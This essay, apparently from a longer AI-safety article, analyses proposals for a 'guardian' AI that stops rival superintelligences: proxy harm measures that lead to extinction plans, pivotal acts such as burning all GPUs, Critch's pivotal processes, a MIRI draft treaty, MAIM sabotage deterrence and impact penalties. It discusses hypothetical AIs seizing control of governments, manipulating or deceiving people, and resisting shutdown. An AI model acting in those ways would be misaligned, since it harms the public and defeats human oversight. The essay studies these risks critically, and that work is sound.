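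Philosophers of self-defence have their own version of the rule. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) describes a defender who can stop a would-be killer either by disarming her, which breaks her rib, or by shooting her dead. If disarming works half the time and shooting works nine times in ten, a rule that requires only the least harm ignores a large difference in the defender's chance of survival. The rule could instead require a sufficiently high chance of success. But if disarming has a 0.85 chance and the threshold is 0.9, the defender may then kill the attacker instead of breaking her rib, for an extra 0.05 chance of success. The same problem arises at any other threshold, because there can always be an option that falls just short of it.

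The article proposes comparing the options in pairs and asking whether the extra reduction in risk justifies the extra harm of the more harmful option. If a rival would cause a harm of 1 and all harms count equally, this is the same as the earlier comparison with a weight of 1, which favours plan B. With a threshold of 0.81, the guardian would have chosen plan C to gain the last 0.01.

A threshold lets designers state an acceptable risk of failure without first deciding how to weigh harm against failure. Otsubo notes that when designers set a penalty for failure instead, it is unclear what chance of failure the resulting policy will have. But the convenience of a fixed threshold has a serious drawback, because the guardian will accept any amount of harm to reach it.

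### Smallest by which measure?

Nobody can measure true harm, so the makers would have to substitute something they can count. Suppose they count separate interventions, and that the plans need these numbers:

| Plan | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0 | 50 | 30 | 90 | 5 |

Persuading governments takes many meetings, and disabling chips means returning whenever somebody builds a new factory. Killing everyone, which is plan E, takes few steps because nobody is left to rebuild anything. Every threshold from 0.11 to 0.9999 now gives plan E. Even if the makers asked for a chance of success barely better than doing nothing, the guardian would still choose extinction, because it takes the fewest steps of any plan that improves on doing nothing.

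Other measures have different faults. The entries below are guesses about invented plans, but the reasons should apply more widely.

| Cost measure | What it tends to favour | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Energy the guardian uses | E | The other plans use energy for 20 years |
| Time until the guardian can stop | E | The other plans need upkeep |
| Laws broken | B if it suffices, otherwise probably D | Persuasion is legal, and whoever controls the legislatures can legalise the rest |
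| People affected | B, then C, then a tie between D and E | A takeover and an extinction both affect everyone |
| Visibility | Secret sabotage, secret control, or a very sudden E | People can't report what they don't notice |

Counting the people affected works best of these, and it agrees with true harm for thresholds up to 0.97. Above that it fails because the count can't exceed the whole population. Counting broken laws could work better than it does in the table if the makers fixed the list at today's laws. The guardian couldn't then legalise its own conduct, and plan E would count as about eight billion murders. However, the count would miss any new way of harming people that today's laws don't mention.

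These measures track harm among the plans that people normally consider. A police operation with fewer raids, for example, usually does less damage than one with more. But the guardian searches all the plans that reach the threshold and picks the one with the lowest count, which may be low for reasons unrelated to how much harm the plan does. Adding more measures rules out some of these harmful plans, but leaving out even one relevant measure can still lead to harm, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found for goals.

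In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse mathematically how much information an objective that scores outcomes must contain to be safe. Their agent also optimises a proxy, and they measure the proxy's quality by its mutual information with the designer's true preferences, which is roughly the number of bits it conveys about them. A message of *k* bits can convey at most *k* bits about those preferences. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits.

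"Number of interventions" is a very short message, so on its own it can carry little information about *h*. A short phrase like "harm to people" could convey much more if the AI had already learned from its training what people mean by harm. But then the training data is part of the message too, and the designer has to consider what that data left out.

In this model, an agent is dangerous because it is competent. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective rearranges the world. This is a problem for the minimal-action rule. Most very simple actions a guardian might take are safe because they achieve nothing, and the threshold excludes plans that achieve nothing. The theorem doesn't transfer exactly, because the model's agent maximises its objective without a threshold, but a guardian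 looking for the smallest sufficient plan is still optimising a proxy.

### How long does the result have to last?

The threshold also says nothing until the makers attach a period to it. Suppose that rivals appear at a constant yearly rate *r*. The chance that none appears in *T* years is then e^(−*rT*), so a required chance *t* allows a rate of at most −ln(*t*) ÷ *T*. The success figures in the running example correspond to yearly rates of about 11.5% for plan A, 1.1% for B, 0.15% for C, 0.025% for D and 0.0005% for E. With true harm as the cost, this gives:

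| Requirement | Highest yearly rate allowed | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% over 5 years | About 2% | B |
| 90% over 20 years | About 0.5% | C |
| 99% over 20 years | About 0.05% | D |
| 99% over 200 years | About 0.005% | E |

The last requirement covers the period Goertzel proposed for the AI Nanny and allows an average of one rival every 20,000 years, a rate so low that few human institutions could guarantee it for any kind of failure.

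An action that only delays rivals does little to prevent them. Suppose the guardian destroys every advanced chip once, which stops all dangerous work for five years, and then switches itself off. The yearly rate then returns to 11.5%, so the chance of getting through all 20 years without a rival is e^(−0.115 × 15), or about 18%, compared with 10% if the guardian had done nothing. To reach 90%, the pause would have to cover all but the last 11 months of the 20 years, and to reach 99%, all but the last month. The guardian therefore has to keep enforcing the ban or do something that nobody can undo. Extinction needs so few interventions because nobody can undo it.

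A constant rate is a simplification. The real rate might rise as chips and methods improve, and enforcement would then have to become stricter. It might also fall if people used the delay to negotiate a lasting ban or learn how to build safe AI. In that case the makers need only ask for the five years, and persuading governments is enough. The safest way to use the rule is therefore to ask for less, but this depends on people having something better ready when the time runs out.

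### Minimising dangerous thinking

All the costs so far describe what the guardian does to the world. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky instead focuses on the AI's thinking. He proposes that the first artificial general intelligence should carry out the least dangerous plan for stopping the next ones from destroying the world six months later. He means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer physical actions that look risky.

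How an AI thinks matters because it may not carry out the plan its makers intended. A plan that is harmless as written can still require the AI to reason in ways that make it much more dangerous if its goals are slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's example is the question "How can I achieve this end using strategies from across every possible domain?" An AI that approaches a chemistry problem this way might find that the easiest solution involves deceiving a chemist. The suggested design would usually search within a single domain. Searches across all domains would be rare, and operators would have to permit each one and check its results.

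This can reverse a ranking. Let *d* be the chance that the thinking a plan requires leads the AI to kill everyone instead of following the plan. The expected harm of ordering the plan is then *d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that disabling chips (plan C) is mostly an engineering problem and has a *d* of 0.05, while persuading every major government (plan B) requires detailed models of human psychology and has a *d* of 0.30. Plan C then has an expected harm of 0.24 and plan B has 0.307, so a programme of documents and meetings is expected to do more harm than 20 years of sabotage. With plan C's numbers fixed, the ranking reverses whenever plan B's *d* exceeds about 0.23.

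Researchers disagree about which kinds of thinking are dangerous. In a September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed having an AI make faster progress on alignment than humans can. The AI would take very little physical action, since it would only write down ideas, but Yudkowsky ranked this as more dangerous than having an AI design molecular machines because it seemed to require writing AI code and modelling human psychology "in tremendous detail". Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems looked less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world, and that AIs might become much better than humans at understanding things without becoming much more inclined to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call it.

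I think the details of a plan matter more here than its general type, and plan B shows why.

A guardian needs little knowledge of psychology to give governments evidence that they can check for themselves. But if it has to reach a high threshold, it has a reason to drift toward winning them over by whatever means work, which takes a great deal of that knowledge.

Developers may also be unable to leave out the dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse blue cars, but learning to drive red cars also teaches it to drive blue ones. An AI that can design molecular machines may also be able to model people, even if its makers never ask it to. Its actions then stay minimal only if it doesn't use that ability.

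### Can anyone measure dangerous thinking?

The closest existing work is on measuring goal-directedness, or how strongly a system's behaviour aims at something. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps an observer predict the system's behaviour. The paper formalises this idea as a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness and gives algorithms for computing it in simple decision problems, whether or not the observer knows the possible goal.

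In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu (2024) points out that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in real settings, and tests a simpler one in toy environments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Even a perfect measure of how strongly an AI pursues a goal wouldn't settle which plan to order, because the makers need to know, before the AI starts, what a plan will require it to think about. If the AI's searches had visible boundaries, the makers could count its searches across domains. But just as a guardian that minimises interventions chooses one massacre over fifty meetings, an AI that minimised this count could run one enormous search instead of fifty short ones.

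The principle is more useful as advice to the AI's makers. If they choose between a few plans in advance, they don't need an exact value of *d*, and their rough judgement is harder to exploit because the AI isn't searching for plans that score well on it. Their judgement can still be wrong, and Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement suggests that it often would be.

### Least privilege and least restrictive means

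Doing no more than necessary has a good record elsewhere. In computer security, the principle of least privilege is to give every program and user only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. A related principle is to forbid everything except a list of permitted actions. If the administrator forgets to list something a program needs, the program stops working and somebody complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions could go unnoticed for years.

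The minimal-action rule, by contrast, permits every action and relies on its measure of size to discourage the bad ones, so a harmful action can count as small if the measure omits the harm. Another difference is that under least privilege the administrator chooses the permissions, whereas a guardian following the rule chooses its own means. A program that prints payslips can't delete the payroll database, even if deletion would be the smallest action that prevents printing errors. Administrators can set these permissions because they know roughly what printing payslips involves, but nobody knows what permissions a guardian would need to reach a 99% chance of success.

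The law comes closer to the guardian's problem, because governments also restrict people's lives to prevent disasters. Sales and Rose (2025), in *Shvidler (App) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, applied the United Kingdom's test of proportionality to sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, had challenged an order that froze his assets worldwide. The test has four stages:

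- whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right
- whether the measure has a rational connection to the aim
- whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising" the aim
- whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests

The third stage is close to the rule for minimal sufficient actions, but the rule has no equivalent of the fourth. Suppose a guardian with a success threshold of 0.999 had to justify to a court its plan to kill everyone. At the third stage, it could truthfully answer that no less harmful plan would suffice. The court would reject the plan at the fourth. A government would then have to accept a lower chance of success, which a guardian with a fixed threshold can't do. The law also forbids some measures whatever the justification. Sales and Rose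 quote an earlier judgment that nothing can justify interfering with the right in article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture.

The law of war has a similar structure. As *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* explains, armed forces must first rule out targets where the harm to civilians would be excessive, then choose the least harmful of the targets that offer a similar advantage. The article also argues that harm to bystanders should count for more than harm to attackers. Nearly everyone a guardian might harm is a bystander, since very few people will ever try to build a superintelligence.

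In each case, people judge what counts as intrusive by referring to a list of interests that others have already agreed to protect. They can also correct a measure after it takes effect. For example, Shvidler can apply for a licence to spend frozen money on basic needs, and can go to court if the government refuses.

But the court upheld the sanctions. Sales and Rose accepted that they were severe and open-ended, and said that sanctions often have to be both to work. They also held that a vital aim can justify a measure with a less direct connection to it. A guardian's makers would claim that their aim is the most vital there is, and a court that reasoned this way might allow them to do much more than freeze bank accounts.

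## Could any modest act stop rival AIs, and who should carry it out?

A court can make a government accept less security than it wants. The people who developed the idea of a pivotal act doubt that humanity can accept less security against rival AIs, because they think a slightly safer world would still eventually get a dangerous superintelligence.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives Yudkowsky's definition, which reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AIs, which don't stop the dealing. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they turn out badly. An act that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable, but it isn't pivotal, and neither is curing cancer.

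By this standard, plan B in the running example might qualify. It raises the chance of 20 years without a rival from 10% to 80%, which could be decisive if people used those years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Destroying every advanced chip once would raise the chance to only about 18%, so it wouldn't qualify.

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, because people have a motive to stretch it. Researchers whose work matters less than they hoped can nearly always find an indirect way it might still help. Suppose somebody uses an AI safety grant to study unemployment among truck drivers. Unemployment could slow growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an arms race. Each step is possible, but truck drivers' jobs are one of a great many influences on growth. If such work counted as pivotal, funders would be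 paying for ordinary academic research that somebody would have done anyway.

The meaning of the term has also changed. Yudkowsky first wrote it up in 2015, and researchers originally called an event "pivotal" if it transformed the long-run future for better or worse, so an AI destroying humanity would count. By late 2021 they were using the word only for events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) objects that some people then stretched it to cover anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan will succeed provided that humanity survives that long.

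Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes making some humans far more intelligent than anyone alive today, along with several jobs for a limited task AGI. One is to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. This is a guardian's mandate with limits on time and harm. But the entry doesn't define "acceptable", and judging by the five plans, most of the difficulty seems to lie there.

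In the entry, Yudkowsky also asks which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did that and not certain other things. Completely safe AIs that can't do anything pivotal are easy to find. His examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

### Is a safe AI too weak to help?

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that no AI falls between the rock and the dangerous superintelligence. The argument has four steps:

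- AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Two years after the leading group can destroy the world, perhaps five others can too.
- If the careful groups hold back, the others carry on. Even an agreement among all the big groups only buys time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely.
- Somebody therefore has to use an AI to stop everyone else.
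- Stopping everyone else takes a lot of power, and an AI with that much power isn't safe merely because it is weak.

An AI is "passively safe" if it is too weak to do much damage whatever it tries to do. A "pivotal weak act" would be something that a passively safe AI could do, but that people can't do now without it, to prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky says that "nothing like that exists". The groups to be stopped are about as capable as the group trying to stop them, and they don't want to stop, so the AI has to contribute something that no human opponent can match.

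Yudkowsky sees no reason why a pivotal weak act should exist, and his argument rests partly on the fact that nobody had named one by 2022. That is some evidence that none exists, but the people looking were a small community with fairly similar ideas about how AI would develop.

The essay's example of a sufficiently powerful act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky doesn't propose doing this, because nanomachines would have to hunt for chips across the whole world, which would make the AI needlessly difficult to align. The example is a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and Yudkowsky uses it to test other people's ideas. If a method for making AI safe wouldn't work on a system that could shut down every GPU in the world, it probably wouldn't work on a system that could perform a pivotal act.

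An overestimate was also more convenient politically. Yudkowsky expects the public will still find every real pivotal act unacceptable. If burning GPUs were the minimal sufficient action, he couldn't have denied advocating it.

Burning every GPU wouldn't be enough on its own, because people would build more. Critics add that every government would then regard the developers as enemies. The developers would need an AI that could defeat the world's armed forces, and they would probably have to govern afterwards, which turns plan C into plan D.

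Yudkowsky's standard for success is also much lower than most people's. *AGI Ruin* would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people while carrying out its pivotal task. Yudkowsky uses this standard to show how far researchers are from making powerful AI safe at all, and adds that anyone who met it could probably reduce the risk a great deal with slightly more effort. Still, the standard allows far more harm than "interfering as little as necessary" suggests.

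### Gentler alternatives

The AI could instead speed up human thought. Arbital describes an AI that builds a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. The AI's makers upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster, so that six months gives each researcher 5,000 years to work on alignment. Bensinger likes a version in which thousands of copies of the best thinkers also monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happens.

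The AI itself only has to build a machine and then stop, because the uploaded people do the guarding. But it still has to be very capable, since it probably has to invent new molecular tools and know more neuroscience than anyone does today. A common objection is that computers able to run human minds at such speeds could also run AIs beyond human level, so a rival might arrive first. The uploaded researchers would also have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and nobody knows how 5,000 years of work would affect their judgement.

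Better defences would make it matter less whether a rival AI arises. Even a fairly weak AI might help build them, for example by finding security flaws. Scher and colleagues think defences are worth building but insufficient. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be able to strike before defenders have fixed every weakness. Superintelligence might also enable kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for.

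AIs could instead try to persuade people. Yudkowsky dismisses the mildest version, an AI that posts well-sourced arguments on social media, because it wouldn't stop a careless laboratory or an eager open-source group. A far more persuasive AI might stop them. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could unite the world peacefully by finding settlements that benefit every side and selling its services as a negotiator. But an AI that can talk every government into an agreement can probably talk them into other things, so it isn't passively safe.

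Verified agreements are a more serious challenge to the argument. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues requires inspectors and laws but no powerful AI. Strictly speaking, it isn't a pivotal weak act, because people could already carry it out without AI. But if it worked, nobody would need to build a powerful AI to stop the others.

Yudkowsky's argument is therefore convincing when one group acts against everyone else's resistance, but much less so when most of the relevant people agree to the act. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so the institute most closely associated with pivotal acts has now drafted a treaty. Some people who still favour pivotal acts see no contradiction, because they count any halt that lasts long enough as pivotal. They suggest that limited AIs could help enforce such a halt, for example by improving cybersecurity.

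### Does the developer have to act alone?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts two premises of the case for a pivotal act: advanced AI could cause human extinction, and if the first safe project lets others continue, one of them will probably build an AI that does. But he would say "if the world lets others continue", because the first developer isn't the only one who can act. He therefore argues that the premises don't imply, as many people infer, that the first developer should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

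A company close to building general AI will probably have produced other startling systems along the way. It could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed such things were possible, and those outsiders could then help regulate AI. Critch thinks people who expect to use force at the last minute have overlooked the help they could get before then.

Critch's readers objected most forcefully by pointing to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world hadn't banned it, even though scientists had demonstrated alarming results, people already understood what a plague was, and no giant industry depended on the work. AI has more money behind it, and its dangers are harder to see. This is a good reason to doubt that demonstrations alone will produce a ban, though one failure doesn't show that governments will always fail.

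Critch also argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can perform it. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Other institutions become reluctant to work with it. As the company grows, employees suspect that some of their colleagues will defect. If it obtains a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use the AI quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Employees who leave will also tell rival laboratories about the plan, which gives those laboratories reason to fear an attack and to hurry.

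In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch considers the plan from a chief executive's point of view. Staff who are willing to violate other companies' property rights for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is. One of them could leave with the AI on a memory stick and use it against the company.

One reply is that the company's original intention hardly matters, because a well-aligned AI would talk its makers out of a bad pivotal act and into a good one. That might be true once the AI exists, but it would not prevent the years of fear and racing beforehand.

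A better reply is that Critch lists the costs of planning to act alone without comparing them with the chance that governments will act together. One critic thought that aiming for a unilateral act makes success more likely by several orders of magnitude, which would outweigh all the costs. To see roughly how much this comparison matters, suppose that the world has to get through 20 more AI projects before anyone can perform a pivotal act or bring a treaty into force. Suppose also that each project normally carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, but that a company's known plan to act alone makes everyone less careful.

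| Risk per project | Chance of surviving 20 projects | How many times likelier to work than the treaty the act must be |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, with no such plan | 67% | – |
| 3% | 54% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 36% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 12% | 5.5 |

If the critic is right about the orders of magnitude, the pivotal act is the better bet in every row. If the act has a 30% chance of working and the treaty has a 20% chance, the act is the better bet only when the plan makes rivals slightly less careful. The act also has to work without killing everyone by mistake, so the difficulty of aligning a powerful AI counts against it here too.

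Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware quickly, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't require nuclear weapons, for emergencies like an AI that has escaped onto the internet. But he objects to AI companies planning and building them. His objection seems right, since a company that did so would both compete with other laboratories and decide when to attack them. But somebody still has to hold the power, and a government that could disable any computer on Earth would frighten other governments too.

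### Acts and processes

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions together produce as large a result as a pivotal act would. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet much more secure and uses a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed some part of it. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it wouldn't constantly alarm everybody else, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

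Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what would happen to a country that refused, and whether the plan would include killing political leaders who opposed it, to keep civilian casualties down. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and suspected that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vaguer.

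Other readers found technical problems with the immune system. A system that detects rogue AIs has to take in data from many untrusted computers and needs frequent updates, which gives a clever AI many ways to attack it. A device simple enough to be made almost impossible to hack would be too simple to recognise a rogue AI. If the emitters use explosives, as one reader supposed, a false alarm would cause an explosion, possibly in another country. These problems don't show that a process is worse than an act, because a single institution that built the same network would face them too.

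Bensinger was willing to consider processes but gave them only about a 2–5% chance of being how humanity is saved, if it is saved. A plan with more steps and more participants has more points of failure, and it can hide the dangerous step in the middle. Bensinger also distinguished between making a project safer and making the world safer. A careful project that gives up pivotal acts becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster caused by somebody else may become more likely. Similarly, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held back new tests, which reduced the risk of harm from faulty ones, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

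A critic of pivotal acts gave them about the same odds of success that Bensinger gave to processes. The critic compared AI to a nuclear power station, where heroic firefighters might occasionally prevent a meltdown but most safety comes from many layers of ordinary protection. In the critic's view, looking for a single decisive act replaces a messy problem with a tidier one that is harder to solve. Bensinger answered that we can learn little about an invention as unusual as AI from general rules about complex systems, and that anyone who relies on such a rule will die if AI turns out to be the exception.

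This disagreement depends mostly on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Laws and security measures have time to accumulate if AI's abilities grow in steps that people can observe, but a process that takes ten years will be too late if one project goes from harmless to unstoppable in a few months.

### The guardian as a target

Other states might strike first to stop anyone from creating a guardian. Turchin and colleagues compare building one to building a doomsday bomb, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought could provoke an enemy even more than an attack. If several countries' AIs were already well advanced, they might resist being shut down, and humanity could perish in a war between AIs or become their hostage. Openly advising developers to program an AI for world control might also bring legal trouble, because a government could classify the AI as a cyberweapon. Researchers might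 then stop sharing any safety work connected with the advice.

The guardian can't remove this danger by choosing a gentler plan. Suppose building it creates a 5% chance of a nuclear war with a true harm of 0.5. The expected harm of plan B then rises from 0.01 to about 0.035, and even plan A, in which the guardian does nothing, has an expected harm of 0.025. If the makers include these figures, they may find it better not to build a guardian at all.

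*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that nuclear powers would risk war over a rival's AI research. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a research programme that looks harmless. But the paper notes that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves.

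Promising not to use the AI this way may not reassure anyone. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that once several groups control AIs capable of improving themselves, whoever attacks first will probably win. The first group to control such an AI can foresee this, so it will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if the attempt is risky. Rival states can follow the same reasoning, so they might fear the first group because of what its AI can do, even if the group has never planned an attack.

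### Destroying chips and controlling people

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, argued in 2025 that the usual pivotal act depends mainly on controlling people. After an AI burned or secretly modified every GPU, people would try to make new ones. If nobody told them why they couldn't, they would see an intolerable restriction on their freedom and rebel. The AI would then have to suppress them for as long as the danger lasted. With that much control over people, it could prevent rivals in many ways, so what it did to the chips would hardly matter.

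One way to avoid this would be to release durable machines that only destroy GPUs. But people would probably design chips that the machines failed to recognise as GPUs, or train AIs more slowly on ordinary processors. Somebody would then have to keep redefining the machines' target, which again means watching what people build. Barten seems right that a lasting ban on chips can't work without lasting control over people. That control could be much lighter if most people accepted the reason for the ban, and Barten proposes to win that acceptance.

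Barten suggests that an aligned AI on the verge of rapid self-improvement should demonstrate its abilities without hurting anyone. It should tell people that the next such AI could kill or suppress them all, explain that regulation could prevent this, and then switch itself off. People would then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI. Barten calls this a "gentle foom", after the slang term for an AI's very rapid self-improvement.

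This mandate has advantages for a guardian. It is limited, because the AI finishes its task and stops. An AI that is about to switch itself off also has much less reason to accumulate power, and it leaves enforcement to people.

The demonstration might backfire, though. It would show every government that superintelligence is possible and how much power it brings, which would give them reason both to ban it and to get it first. The case of gain-of-function research suggests that frightening demonstrations don't reliably lead to bans. The AI would also have to choose what to show and say, and a superintelligence could easily manipulate people while trying to inform them. If its makers required a 99% chance of success, it would have a strong incentive to manipulate them.

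The proposal also requires an AI that is already very powerful but still reliably switches itself off, so it still faces the problem of passive safety. A law against building superintelligence is "voluntary" in the sense that society chooses to pass it, but it still coerces those who want to build superintelligence. It does have public consent and courts behind it, which a guardian acting on its own wouldn't have.

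### A treaty with the same mandate

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would give a guardian AI's job to governments. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

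Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The chips could still run existing AIs.

The treaty also bans some research, though Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years anyone could match today's prohibited systems with a training run too small to need approval. The ban addresses Yudkowsky's point that an agreement only buys time unless hardware and software both stop advancing. Enforcement might be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.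 Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

If a state refuses to comply, the coalition begins with diplomacy and sanctions. If these fail, its members can escalate to "other means" of disrupting the project. Tegmark's gatekeeper also starts gently and then does whatever proves necessary, so the treaty doesn't exclude plan C. But the treaty leaves each escalation to people, who can decide that the next step isn't worth the harm.

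Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. It would end when conditions improved, for instance when researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years. A halt that long would need a very low yearly failure rate, based on the earlier calculation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that secret projects might defeat the halt, and that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating that risk and building superintelligence themselves.

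Keeping the chips makes the treaty more acceptable but less secure, because a country that withdrew could start training almost at once. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give others much longer to respond. Dismantling them would be a legal version of burning all GPUs, and Scher and colleagues reject it as too costly.

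The treaty's monitoring could also help an authoritarian government. Its drafters reply that unrestricted development is worse, because if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up controlling it. This reply is reasonable if someone is likely to build superintelligence soon without the treaty. It is less convincing if superintelligence is a long way off, because the surveillance would begin immediately and the benefit would come much later.

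Governments haven't agreed to any of this, which is the obvious weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They therefore suggest building up to the full treaty in stages. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made a similar case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. Bourgon wanted governments to develop the ability to stop frontier AI and verify that others had stopped, so they would at least have the option.

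### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also prevent rival superintelligences without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), which they compare to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*).

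Under MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence can expect other states to sabotage the project. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the project's data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. MAIM aims to stabilise threats that would exist anyway.

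Under deterrence, every major power takes on the guardian's job of stopping the others from gaining dominance through AI. This would probably also rule out a national guardian AI, since a project to build one would look like the bid for dominance that the other powers had threatened to sabotage. The pre-emptive strikes that Turchin and colleagues warned about would in effect become official policy.

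Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down. But they worry that better surveillance could make secret sabotage impossible and AI projects could become resistant to cyberattacks, leaving missile strikes as the only remaining threat. A state would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and attacking a nuclear power. States also can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so a state might strike too early or notice the danger too late.

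In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. By October 2026, the leading powers had adopted neither a ban nor a managed slowdown, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper finds that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urges the United States to avoid provoking it into a race. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals", which China is very unlikely to see as a mandate to keep everyone safe.

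## How can an AI be penalised for side effects, and how well has it worked?

A company or coalition of governments that sends out a guardian will want it to leave alone anything unrelated to rival AIs. In the running example, the makers could get this by subtracting *w* × *h* from the chance of success, but nobody knows how to compute *h*, the true harm. An impact measure is a substitute for *h* that a program might be able to compute. It measures how much the AI changes the world, or what anyone can do in it, ideally without depending on whether the change is good.

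Penalising all change makes some sense because the world is already fairly well arranged for people. A random change is therefore more likely to be very bad than very good, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues. Most proposals have the AI maximise

task reward − λ × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the current state of the world, and *s*′ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The measure *d* is the distance between the two, and λ (lambda) is a weight like *w* in the running example. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses this form to review the field, and treats the baseline, the measure and the weight as three separate design problems.

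### Compared with what?

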